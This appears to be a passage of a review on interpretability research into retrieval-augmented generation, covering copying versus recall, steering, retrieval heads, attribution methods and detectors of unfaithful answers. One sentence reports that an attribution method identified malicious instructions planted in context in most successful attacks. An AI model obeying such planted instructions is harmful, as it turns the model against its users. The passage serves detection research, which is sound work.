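| Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634. | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been the capital since 1634. | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| In 1634, Milan became the official capital of Italy. | Stockholm | 0.64 |

ATLAS copied "Milan" when the document mentioned Sweden and otherwise kept to "Stockholm". The most confident copy came from the sentence about Milan being well known, which does not answer the question. If these examples are typical, the model's apparent judgement of relevance may be mostly name matching.

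Farahani and Johansson tested copying and relevance in separate experiments. For copying, they compared documents containing the true object with documents containing the false one, and patched one state at a time. Nearly all of the effect was at the object tokens ("Milan"), with almost none at the subject ("Sweden") or the words for the relation ("capital").

To find which type of block the effect passed through, they also restored a state while holding either all the feed-forward outputs or all the attention outputs at their values from the corrupted run. Holding the feed-forward outputs fixed removed much of the object tokens' effect, mainly in the middle layers. Attention contributed less, and in later layers. They suggest that the feed-forward blocks translate the name into a form that the decoder can use, but the experiment shows only that the effect depends on these blocks.

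To test the role of relevance, the researchers left the false object in the document and added noise to the subject or the relation. If noise on "Sweden" makes ATLAS answer "Stockholm" again, copying "Milan" depends on that word. The subject and the relation mattered about equally. In the early layers, restoring the states at these words brought back the copying. In later layers, restoring the state at the object brought it back, even though the noise had been on other words. By then, the state at "Milan" evidently depended on whether the rest of the sentence matched the question.

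This sequence, first relevance and then copying, is the most detailed account from these early studies, but where it occurs in the model may be specific to ATLAS. In an encoder, a document token can attend to the question wherever it appears, but in the decoder-only models used in most current RAG systems, the causal mask prevents this when the document comes first, so the document and question have to be matched at a later token. The layer boundaries are also imprecise because the researchers restored six consecutive layers at a time when patching feed-forward or attention outputs. Passages from ATLAS's own retriever gave similar results, so the artificial templates probably don't explain the findings.

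They report that the total effect was about one standard deviation larger when ATLAS followed the document than when it answered from memory. This result adds little, since they had sorted the cases by whether the false object changed the answer.

### Making a model copy or recall

If relevance controls copying, then changing a model's representation of relevance should change its answers. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried this with three small instruction-tuned models. They placed a false object in sentences that either answered the question or had nothing to do with it, averaged the hidden states for each kind, and subtracted:

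v = mean state (irrelevant sentence) − mean state (relevant sentence)

They then added αv to a hidden state in new prompts. A positive α should make the model treat the document as irrelevant, and a negative α should make it treat the document as relevant. The table gives the success rate on PopQA at the best layer when they changed the hidden state at the false object.

| Model | From copying to memory (α = 30) | From memory to copying (α = −3) |
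|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

These success rates are higher for recall, so the title's claim that copying is easier to induce refers to the effort needed. Inducing copying took a vector one tenth as long, hardly affected the model's fluency, and worked at the subject, the object or the last token. Inducing recall worked only at the object, where the added vector reduced later attention to the false object and raised attention to the subject. Adding the recall vector at the last token reduced copying without bringing back the remembered answer, which suggests that the model had already taken in the document's answer by then.

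Strong interventions in this experiment (α = 100 or −100) made the models' text collapse, but the scores for the target answer often stayed high. A vector that long pushes the hidden state far outside its normal range, and a score based only on whether the right name appears can miss the damage to the text.

Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, changed smaller units in Llama-3.1-8B. Like Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, they edited the features into which a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state. For each feature, they computed a separation score:

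separation = share of document-based answers with the feature active − share of memory-based answers with the feature active

They did the same for refusals and other answers. Then they added high-scoring features one at a time to the state at the final prompt position, each at a strength tuned for that feature, and tested each one on 300 questions.

Many individual features switched the model from using its memory to using the document, or from refusing to answering, in nearly 100% of cases. Switching it from the document to memory was less reliable. Features chosen at random had much weaker effects. The best features also worked in the instruction-tuned version of the model, and with up to five documents they still switched refusals on or off in at least about 80% of cases.

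Xin and colleagues counted an answer as document-based if enough of its words came from the document, so a switch could succeed without improving the answer. For example, one question asks which company used Saint Helena as a port, and the retrieved passage mentions only a Royal Mail Ship. "Royal Mail Ship" counts as a success for document-based answering, even though the remembered answer, "East India Company", is correct.

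The original prompt told the model to output "Unknown" if the passage had no relevant information. When the researchers changed this word to "NULL", features from layer 19 or earlier carried over to the new prompt much better than later ones, whose success rate fell to about zero. The later features had been promoting the word "Unknown" rather than refusal in general. This fits the earlier explanation that late hidden states mostly reflect the reply the model is about to give.

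Single neurons have much smaller effects. The 12 neurons that Tighidet and colleagues switched off in Phi-1.5 are entropy neurons, which write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Such neurons barely change the ranking of tokens but do change how widely the model spreads its probability over them. The researchers chose neurons whose output vectors lay largely in those directions and had similar effects on the scores of all tokens.

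The table shows how often an answer that had matched neither source changed to the document's answer when they switched the neurons off.

| Model | Changed to the document's answer |
|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 3.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2% |

Small numbers are expected because the models always picked the most likely token, and a neuron that only sharpened or flattened the distribution could never change which token that is. As a control, the researchers switched off 100 random sets of neurons. Switching off the entropy neurons changed more answers than switching off about 99% of these sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91% in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The entropy neurons therefore have a small effect on copying, which is clearly distinguishable from chance only in some models.

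### Why a small effect does not rule a state out

A model may keep several copies of the same information, in which case changing one of them has no effect. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a study of how models infer a task from examples in the prompt, reports that a probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy, but replacing the state at one position never made the model switch to another task, at any of 28 layers. Replacing the states at the outputs of all the examples at once made up to 96% of answers switch at layer 8, but almost none by layer 16.

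Retrieved passages often repeat each other, so the same could happen in RAG. Wadhwa and colleagues avoided this by including the answer only once, but that makes their documents less like real search results.

A small effect can also mean that the model needs several things at once. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct add a citation marker after its answer. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one of matching token structure, then patched activations between the two runs in both directions. They measured how patching changed the score for an opening bracket minus the score for a full stop, as a share of the total effect.

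Moving one component's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the effect. But moving the output of a single attention head in layer 15 from the irrelevant run into the relevant one removed over 60% of it. The effect seems to require several components together, so restoration alone would have made this head look unimportant.

When van Dort and Heuss instead amplified many of the important components together by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had missed. The hidden state at the answer was not among those that most affected whether the model cited a document, so the model might cite one even when its answer came from memory.

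*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* shows that, in Qwen3-8B-Base, other tokens can matter without passing on any content. Each prompt contained a statement with a name in it, such as that Einstein is a friend, and a question about it, such as who the friend is. Blocking attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers caused few or no errors when those layers were in the first half of the model, but many when they were in the second half. The errors were concentrated in two groups of layers, just past the middle and at the end. Copying at the end is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layers mainly restore parametric knowledge.

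The researchers then blocked the other prompt tokens, but not the final position, from attending to the name. Almost half of the answers now used a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt types, many answers were wrong or contained no name, and the final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply. Restoring that attention corrected almost all of these errors. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* concludes that the other tokens usually help the final position find the name and seldom store the name themselves. So in the Space Needle prompt, a knockout between "city" and "New York" could change the answer even if "city" never stored "New York".

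The layers that carry the content also depend on where it is going. *METER* (2026) reports a knockout in Qwen3-4B that blocked the route from the evidence in a prompt to a list of answer options, either in layers 1 to 24 or in all later layers. It concludes that the model has gathered the evidence by layer 24 and does not return to it. That would leave no role for a late copying stage, but the knockout blocked the route to the answer options, not the route to the final prompt position.

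### Larger and instruction-tuned models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have repeated the experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues on larger, instruction-tuned models. Ghosh and colleagues named models above 13 billion parameters as future work. One obstacle is that causal tracing needs a separate run for every layer and token. A prompt of 150 tokens in a 32-layer model takes 4,800 runs. A prompt with 20 passages of 256 words, the amount Yeh and Li retrieved, would take over 160,000 runs, and each run would process much more text. This is why most of the evidence comes from documents of a few sentences.

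Model size alone does not prevent such work. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports indirect effects for the attention heads of Llama-3.1 70B, although the task was to infer from patterns in the prompt, not to answer from retrieved documents.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It patches four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts that combine a retrieved text with a "skill", a set of instructions for the task. For example, the skill requires a vegan recipe, but the retrieved text describes a tiramisu with eggs and mascarpone. Because the retrieved text conflicts with the instructions, the experiment does not test the choice between the retrieved text and the model's memory.

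Jiang and colleagues ran the model with a retrieved text that conflicts with the instructions and with one that supports them, then moved states from the supporting run into the conflicting one. They measured the log-probability of valid answers minus that of invalid ones. In Gemma-3-12B, this difference rose by 4.963 when they replaced the state at an early token of the answer, but by only 0.465 when they replaced the states across the retrieved text. They infer that the text's influence has already moved into the state from which the model writes its answer.

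The design explains part of this contrast. The state at the answer is next to the output, whereas replacing the retrieved text's states left all other activations as they were in the conflicting run, including any document content that had already spread to other tokens. Document content did spread this way. The researchers identified directions that distinguish the two runs and removed them from what attention carried to the answer. In Llama-3-8B, removing directions found outside the retrieved text improved the outcome by 0.632, compared with 0.113 for directions found within it.

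They also tested attention weights and content separately by replacing either the weights A(i, j) or the content M · x(j) in each head with those from the supportive run. Across the whole prompt, replacing only the content produced 65% to 83% of the improvement from replacing both, while replacing only the weights produced 8% to 15%. In these prompts, a high attention weight on the document would therefore be little help in predicting the model's answer.

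States from the supportive run may improve the outcome by adding a reminder of the instructions instead of removing the influence of the tiramisu recipe. Across nine models, an average of 78.2% of answers were valid when the retrieved text restated the instructions, 25.7% when it conflicted with them, and 32.7% when there was no retrieved text. Most of the gap between supportive and conflicting text comes from the supportive text helping. For Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers tested only on its answers, the rate was slightly higher with a conflicting text (38.0%) than with none (35.6%).

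When the models continued writing after the intervention on attention, the share of valid answers rose by 5.9 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 5.5 in Qwen3-14B. The gap between the restated instructions and the conflicting text was more than 58 points in both models, so the intervention affected only a small part of the behaviour.

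## Attention heads that carry document content and their use for attribution

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the content that attention carried mattered far more than the attention weights. Researchers studying attention heads still often start with the weights, because the model already computes them and each one corresponds to a particular place in the document. If researchers can find the heads that copy from documents, they might be able to use the weights to identify the sentence an answer came from with almost no extra computation.

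### How one head copies a word

Each head has four matrices. Two of them determine where the head attends, by turning the state at position i into a query vector q(i) and the state at position j into a key vector k(j). The raw attention score is

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. The softmax turns the scores into the weights A(i, j). The other two matrices, V and O, determine what the head copies. As *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* writes it, the head first computes

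z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · V · x(j), summed over all positions j ≤ i

and then adds O · z(i) to the residual stream. The product of O and V is the matrix M from the earlier formula. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers but z(i) has only 128, so one head can pass on only a small part of what a state contains.

In the Space Needle prompt, suppose the query at the colon after "Answer" matches the key at "New" in the document. The head gives "New" a weight of 0.6, the first token of the prompt 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 combined. It multiplies the state at "New" by M, scales the result by 0.6 and adds it to the state at the colon. Ignoring normalisation, if a weight of 1 would raise the output score for "New" by 5 points, a weight of 0.6 raises it by 3.

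The weight of 0.3 on the first token is typical. The weights must sum to 1, so when there is nothing for a head to copy, it puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *AttnComp* (2025) reports a related pattern in which attention to the first token of the retrieved context increases as the context becomes less relevant.

A head can give "New" a high attention weight without copying the word, because M may map the hidden state there to a vector near zero or to a direction that lowers the score for "New".

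### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, gave copying heads their usual name, retrieval heads. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. A head copies a token if, when the model produces that token, the head's highest weight is on the same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is

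score(h) = number of needle tokens that head h copies / number of tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. Fine-tuned models had nearly the same retrieval heads as their base models.

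When the researchers switched off the top 50 heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%, while switching off random heads lowered scores much less. Mistral-7B's F1 score on questions about recent news articles fell by up to 23.1%. However, the retrieval score measures only verbatim copying and doesn't account for what a head writes to the residual stream.

### Heads selected by the question

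Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy a word. Their score measures how much attention the question tokens pay to the relevant document:

score(h) = (1 / number of question tokens) · Σ A(i, j)

where i runs over the question tokens and j over the tokens of the relevant document. They needed only 70 examples from a realistic long-context task, with labels for the relevant documents but no answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the older score. Switching off the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, a much larger effect than with the old set.

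The two scores cover different steps in the route from document to answer, so neither set of heads alone would fully describe that route. The older score covers the position from which the model produces the answer, while the new one covers the question tokens, which may pick up document content or help the final position attend to it.

Some heads attend to a passage whatever the question, for instance because it comes last. To correct for this, *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, subtracts the attention the same passage receives under an uninformative question. Zhang and colleagues make the same correction, with "N/A" as the question, when they rank passages using the heads they selected. On long chat histories, the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B placed 91.8% of the relevant passages in the top ten, compared with 85.3%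 for a method that uses all heads. *DySCO* (2026) uses these heads during generation to decide which parts of a long context should get more attention.

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such attention affects answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and ranked heads by their attention to that document during the reply. The top head's average attention weight on that document was 0.29 when the answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong.

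They then changed the relevant document's total attention weight π to π^τ and rescaled the other weights to fit. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.85. Doing this in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% that the model reached when given only the relevant document. Lowering the document's weight in the same heads cut accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% without that document. The heads clearly affect whether the model uses a document. But the intervention requires knowing in advance which document is relevant, and applying it to 600 heads made the model perform worse than it did with no intervention.

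### Different heads for different tokens

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that copied often changed from one step to the next. An average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. A fixed list of heads does not account for these changes within an answer.

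Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with fixed lists using the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It was 0.35 for the 20 heads with the highest average scores and 0.12 for the top 100. With 13 active heads, the similarity to a list of 100 can be at most 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that about 95% of the active heads were on the list. By the same calculation, roughly two thirds were in the top 20. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' interpretation of the drop as evidence that even a longer list misses most of the active heads. The active heads vary, but mostly within a fixed set of about a tenth of all heads.

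Switching off the heads that were active at each step damaged retrieval far more than switching off the same number from the fixed list. The experiment's design explains part of this difference, because the researchers first ran the model to see which word it would produce and then removed the heads attending to that word. The result still suggests that relying on one head to attribute every token is risky.

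### A circuit for the document and one for memory

Basu and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for an answer by intervening on them. They built two probe datasets of 1,000 questions. The copy dataset contains prompts like the Space Needle one, with a false answer in the context. In the memory dataset, a dash replaces the true answer. For example, a passage about Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, places it in "Africa" in the copy dataset and in "—" in the memory dataset.

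For each prompt, they also prepared a corrupted version with an unrelated subject and answer. They copied one component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run at the final prompt position and kept all later components at their clean values. This form of activation patching isolates the component's direct effect on the output. They scored each set of components by

score = 1 − P(original answer after patching)

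and kept adding components until the score was high. In Vicuna-7B, Phi-3 and Llama-3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to push the score for document answers above 0.95, which means that the answer's average probability fell below 5%. For memory answers, more than 30 heads were necessary. Feed-forward blocks also mattered more for memory, although in Llama-3-8B the last feed-forward block alone reached 0.9 for document answers.

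Basu and colleagues call the two sets the context-faithfulness and memory-faithfulness circuits. Removing the context-faithfulness circuit from Llama-3-8B cut its accuracy on NQ-Swap from 84% to 12%, so the circuit's components matter beyond the data used to find them. However, some of its heads may carry the subject of the question rather than the document's answer, because the corrupted prompts also changed the subject.

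The circuits also overlap, although they are described as distinct. For Llama-3-8B, the published lists contain 14 document heads and 83 memory heads, and six heads are on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about one head. One of the six is head 24 in layer 17, which attends almost exclusively to the answer in the document.

### One head as a citation

Basu and colleagues base their proposed attribution method, ATTNATTRIB, on heads like this one. They choose a head from the document circuit that concentrates its attention within the context on a few tokens.

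1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. For each answer token, the method finds the context token with the highest weight from the chosen head and takes the sentence around it.
3. It ranks these sentences by that weight and returns the top few.

ATTNATTRIB requires no extra run of the model. On several datasets with short answers copied from the text, it identified the source sentence more accurately than asking the model for a citation, comparing sentence embeddings or using gradients. Adding that sentence to the prompt raised answer accuracy by up to 9%. ATTNATTRIB was less accurate when the answer was not copied. Its F1 was 0.14 on yes/no comparison questions, because "yes" has no counterpart in the document, but rose to 0.48 when the model had to include supporting words in its answer.

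A more serious problem appeared in the memory dataset, where the chosen head still attended strongly to the dash in the document even when the model answered from memory. For the answer "Antarctica", ATTNATTRIB would thus cite the sentence that places Vinson Massif in "—", although that sentence cannot have supplied the name. The method always returns a sentence, even when the answer came from memory. A head's attention to a passage therefore does not prove that the model used it.

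This experiment has limited implications for real conflicts because a dash is not a plausible location, so the passage contained no competing answer. The passage also still mentioned the Ellsworth Mountains and an icy landscape, which may have helped the model recall Antarctica. A separate test would need to measure whether the head attends as strongly to "Africa" when the passage says "Africa" but the model answers "Antarctica" instead.

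At its normal strength, this attention was not enough to determine the output, but raising it changed the answers. Basu and colleagues multiplied the highest raw attention score in the context by 10 in every head of the document circuit's top three attention layers. The model then gave the document's answer to 92% of the questions in the memory dataset. When they instead removed the direct contribution of the main feed-forward blocks in the memory circuit, it gave the document's answer to 68%. If the contexts were as described, the "document's answer" was the dash, so the heads copied it even though it made no sense as an answer.

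Citations that the model writes itself have a different weakness: they can point to a document that mentions the right name but did not supply the answer. van Dort and Heuss found that whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation depends partly on matching names. In a prompt about the capital of Uganda, replacing the hidden state at "Uganda" in the question could add or remove the citation, although the question's wording was the same in both runs. The hidden state evidently recorded that the name had already appeared in the document.

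### Heads for reading the prompt and heads for recall

Kahardipraja and colleagues sorted heads by their contribution to the answer instead of their attention weights. Their method in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* starts from the output score of the answer and distributes it backwards through the layers, so that every head receives a share, called its relevance. This takes one backward pass. They compared answers taken from a false document with correct answers given without any document:

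D(h) = mean relevance of h with the document − mean relevance of h without it

The 100 heads with the highest values are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in-context heads dominate the middle layers, while some parametric heads are in early layers, where they may add facts about the subject to the question's hidden states.

Removing 20 heads of the relevant type lowered recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the reply, by 14% to 64%. Removing 20 in-context heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 heads selected with the older retrieval score. Removing in-context heads also lowered recall when there was no document, which suggests that some of them process the question. The researchers therefore divided them into task heads, whose relevance falls on the question, and retrieval heads, whose relevance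 falls on the answer in the document. Task heads peak in the middle layers and retrieval heads in deeper ones.

They tested these roles by transplanting head outputs between prompts about different people.

- They saved the task heads' outputs for a question such as where someone studied and added them at the end of Mila Kunis's biography, with no question in the prompt. The model continued with "University of California".
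- They saved the parametric heads' outputs from an unfinished sentence about Albert Einstein and added them to a question about Mike Tyson's occupation. The model answered "physicist".
- For retrieval heads, they moved nothing. They hid the title of a poem in a biography and raised the heads' attention to it, to see whether the model would copy the title.

The table shows recall in percent, with the result for random heads in brackets.

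| Heads | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
| Parametric heads | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| Retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

Retrieval heads thus copy almost anything they attend to strongly enough, which agrees with the 92% that Basu and colleagues found. The parametric heads transferred the right fact in fewer than half the cases. Recall probably also needs the feed-forward blocks, which this study did not examine.

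### Tracking the source of each token

Kahardipraja and colleagues then built a source tracker that checks both where a retrieval head attends and what it writes. It applies the logit lens to each head's output at the last position:

L(h, t) = norm( O · z ) · W[t]

Here W[t] is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, so L(h, t) measures how strongly head h promotes that token. A linear probe combines the heads' L values for the next token and predicts whether that token came from the document or from memory. To locate the source, the tracker adds up the heads' attention weights, giving more influence to heads that the probe relies on and that promote the token, and returns the position with the highest total.

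| Model | AUROC, document or memory | Source located by the tracker | Source located by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.95 | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral | 0.98 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.94 | 84% | 96% |

The last column gives the accuracy of tracing relevance back to the input, which requires the additional backward pass.

This design avoids the error that ATTNATTRIB would make in the memory dataset. If the retrieval heads attend to "New York" but the model outputs "Seattle", they promote "New" and give "Seattle" a low score, so the tracker should attribute "Seattle" to memory.

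The tracker has more difficulty when the document also contains "Seattle", because the heads would then promote "Seattle" even if the model would have given that answer without them. The researchers trained the probe on NQ-Swap with false answers in the documents, so the training data do not include this case. The AttriWiki probe lost much of its accuracy outside its training data, and the tracker may too.

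### Scoring an attribution by removing text

To check whether a cited sentence caused an answer, one can delete it and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define the score for the k highest-ranked sentences as

drop = ln P(answer | full context) − ln P(answer | context without the top k sentences)

If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "New York" from 0.50 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by ln 10 ≈ 2.30. A better attribution method picks sentences whose deletion causes a larger drop. A second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the method's scores correctly rank the effects of deleting random sets of sentences.

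For longer answers, Basu and colleagues used a variant of the drop, dividing the change by the log-probability without the cited text and taking the absolute value. Removing sentences selected with ATTNATTRIB had a larger effect than removing those selected with other methods. However, because of the absolute value, a sentence that made the answer less likely would also count as a good citation.

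Deleting one sentence at a time can miss repeated information, such as when two sentences both place the Space Needle in New York. The log-odds in the table are ln(P / (1 − P)).

| Sentences left in the prompt (invented example) | P("New York") | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Only the first | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Only the second | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 |

Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both would get a score of zero. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, deletes random sets of sentences instead. It then fits a linear model,

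log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σ w(i) · v(i)

where v(i) is 1 if sentence i stays in the prompt and 0 if not. The weight w(i) is the sentence's score. A penalty keeps most weights at zero, since only a few sentences usually matter. Fitted to the four rows above without the penalty, the model gives each sentence a weight of 2.64, half of the total effect.

With only 32 random deletions per answer, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention, gradients, sentence similarity and one-at-a-time deletion. Attention averaged over all heads came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did badly in Phi-3-mini. The comparison somewhat favours ContextCite because it both learns from deletions and is judged by them. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text in over 95% of successful attacks.

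Deletion can also miss a sentence that the model used. If both the document and the model's memory contain "Seattle", deleting the sentence that contains it hardly lowers the probability of "Seattle", even if retrieval heads copied the word from the document in the original run. The score only measures whether the model needed the sentence. ATTNATTRIB makes the opposite mistake when it cites a sentence that had no effect on the answer.

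### Comparing whole predictions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence at a time but compare the model's full predictions, not just the probability of the original answer. For each answer token, they compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction P with the full context and the prediction Q without the sentence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ m) + ½ KL(Q ‖ m), with m = (P + Q) / 2

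KL(P ‖ m) is the average of log₂(P/m), weighted by P. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and at most 1 bit. It is about 0.40 bits if a deletion lowers the probability of "New" from 0.8 to 0.1 and "Seattle" has the remaining probability both before and after. ARC-JSD adds up the divergences for all answer tokens and selects the sentence whose deletion gives the highest total. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the word "two" contributes the most, as it should.

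ARC-JSD found the right sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than the methods it was compared with, and was up to three times as fast. Its speed depends on the length of the context. On MuSiQue, one of the three datasets, ARC-JSD needs about 94 extra runs because each context has an average of 94 sentences, while ContextCite can work with 32 runs.

A larger problem with the accuracy figure is that Li and colleagues aim at contributive attribution but count a sentence as correct if it matches the dataset's label for the supporting sentence. A model might answer from memory, or from a different sentence, and the labelled sentence would still count as correct. The deletion score that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use tests causation more directly.

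Li and colleagues also computed the divergence for single heads by comparing the logit-lens predictions from each head's output with and without the top sentence. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, the heads with the largest values were mostly in the higher layers. This partly agrees with Wu and colleagues, who found retrieval heads in both middle and higher layers. Removing the top ten heads changed the answers by 2.23 on the divergence scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. That difference is modest, since the random result varied by 0.76.

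Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage if every sentence has a divergence below 0.02 bits, an option that ATTNATTRIB lacks. But two sentences with the same answer would also have low divergences, as in the Space Needle table. Low divergences for every sentence are therefore good evidence that the model used no passage only if the retrieved documents do not repeat each other.

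### Learning which heads predict the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, combined the two approaches. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ(h) and scores a sentence by

score(sentence) = Σ θ(h) · attention of head h to the sentence, summed over all heads

where the attention is the average over the answer tokens. They learn the coefficients once per model, by deleting random parts of the context in a set of training examples and fitting the scores to the effects. Afterwards, a new answer needs no deletions. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal. Head 4 in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, while two other heads attended to unrelated words. Averaging would mix all three, whereas AT2 can learn to rely on the useful one.

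AT2 performed about as well as methods that delete text for every answer, with a fraction of the computation. It uses many heads, so it depends less on any single one than ATTNATTRIB does. But its coefficients are the same for every token, while the heads that copy vary from one token to the next. It also learns from deletions, so it has the same trouble as those methods in attributing answers that the model can produce without the document.

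## Detecting unfaithful answers from hidden states

Attribution methods such as AT2 try to find the sentence behind an answer. Detectors of unfaithful answers have the simpler task of flagging answers that contradict the retrieved documents or go beyond them. Researchers call such content "hallucination", even if it is true. Attention brings document content into the residual stream, while feed-forward blocks supply much of what a model recalls from its weights. Many detectors use hidden states and are based on the hypothesis that an answer departs from the document when too little document content enters the stream, or when feed-forward blocks add too much recalled content.

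Researchers usually test detectors of unfaithful answers on RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied text. The models answered questions, summarised news and turned structured records into prose. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages, and an answer counts as unfaithful if it contains at least one.

### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, gave each half of the hypothesis its own score. For the first, they take the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most from position i and average their last-layer states. Calling this average e, the external context score is

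cos( e, h(L, i) )

where L is the last layer. The parametric knowledge score applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward block and measures the change:

JSD( p before the block, p after the block )

They computed both scores for Llama2-7B on RAGTruth's training answers. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones. In the later feed-forward blocks, the parametric score was higher for unfaithful answers. The detector combines the two, using selected heads and late blocks, and averages over the answer's tokens:

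score = α · Σ parametric scores − β · Σ context scores

A second version splits the document and the answer into chunks. It pairs each answer chunk with the document chunk that receives the most attention, then compares the two with a separate embedding model.

The better version reached an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth for Llama2-7B, 0.82 for Llama2-13B and 0.75 for Llama3-8B. The best of the other methods were 1.6 to 4.3 points behind. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses sparse-autoencoder features instead of these two scores, later reported more than 0.80 for both Llama2 models.

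Both scores have somewhat misleading names. The context score uses the last-layer states of document tokens, which the model never uses to generate the answer. It measures how similar the answer is to the attended text, so an answer from memory that agrees with the document would also score highly.

The parametric score measures how much a block changes the prediction, not where the new content comes from. Suppose a feed-forward block lowers the probability of "New", which begins the document's city, from 0.6 to 0.2 and raises the probability of "Seattle", the remembered city, from 0.2 to 0.7. Treating all other tokens as one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.19 bits. The reverse change would also score 0.19, because the divergence is symmetric.

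To test for causation, Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. Separately, they multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Each change reduced the likelihood of faithful answers much more than the same change to neighbouring heads or blocks did, so these components matter for writing faithful answers. But a tenfold increase is far outside a block's normal range, so the test does not show that ordinary variation in these blocks causes unfaithful answers.

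Sun, Zang and colleagues' analysis of failures weakens the first half of the hypothesis. For each unfaithful answer by Llama2-7B, they found the document span with the most attention and had GPT-4o judge whether it could expose the error, which it could in 77.5% of cases. Most failures therefore happened with attention on relevant text, and they conclude that the model usually loses the content later.

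### Feed-forward activity in correct citations

If feed-forward blocks mainly add recalled content that competes with the document, weakening them should make answers more faithful to it. *ParamMute* (2025) reports that suppressing selected feed-forward blocks made answers more faithful than suppressing attention blocks or whole layers did. However, removing the suppression step from the full method raised its measured reliance on memory by only about 0.8%.

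Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found the opposite pattern in citations. They had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write long reports from up to 15 documents and examined the states at each citation number. Correct citations had larger feed-forward updates than wrong ones, which they measured by the length of the vector:

force = ‖u(ℓ, i)‖

They suggest that recalled knowledge can confirm what a document states. Correct citations also came with more attention to the first token of the prompt.

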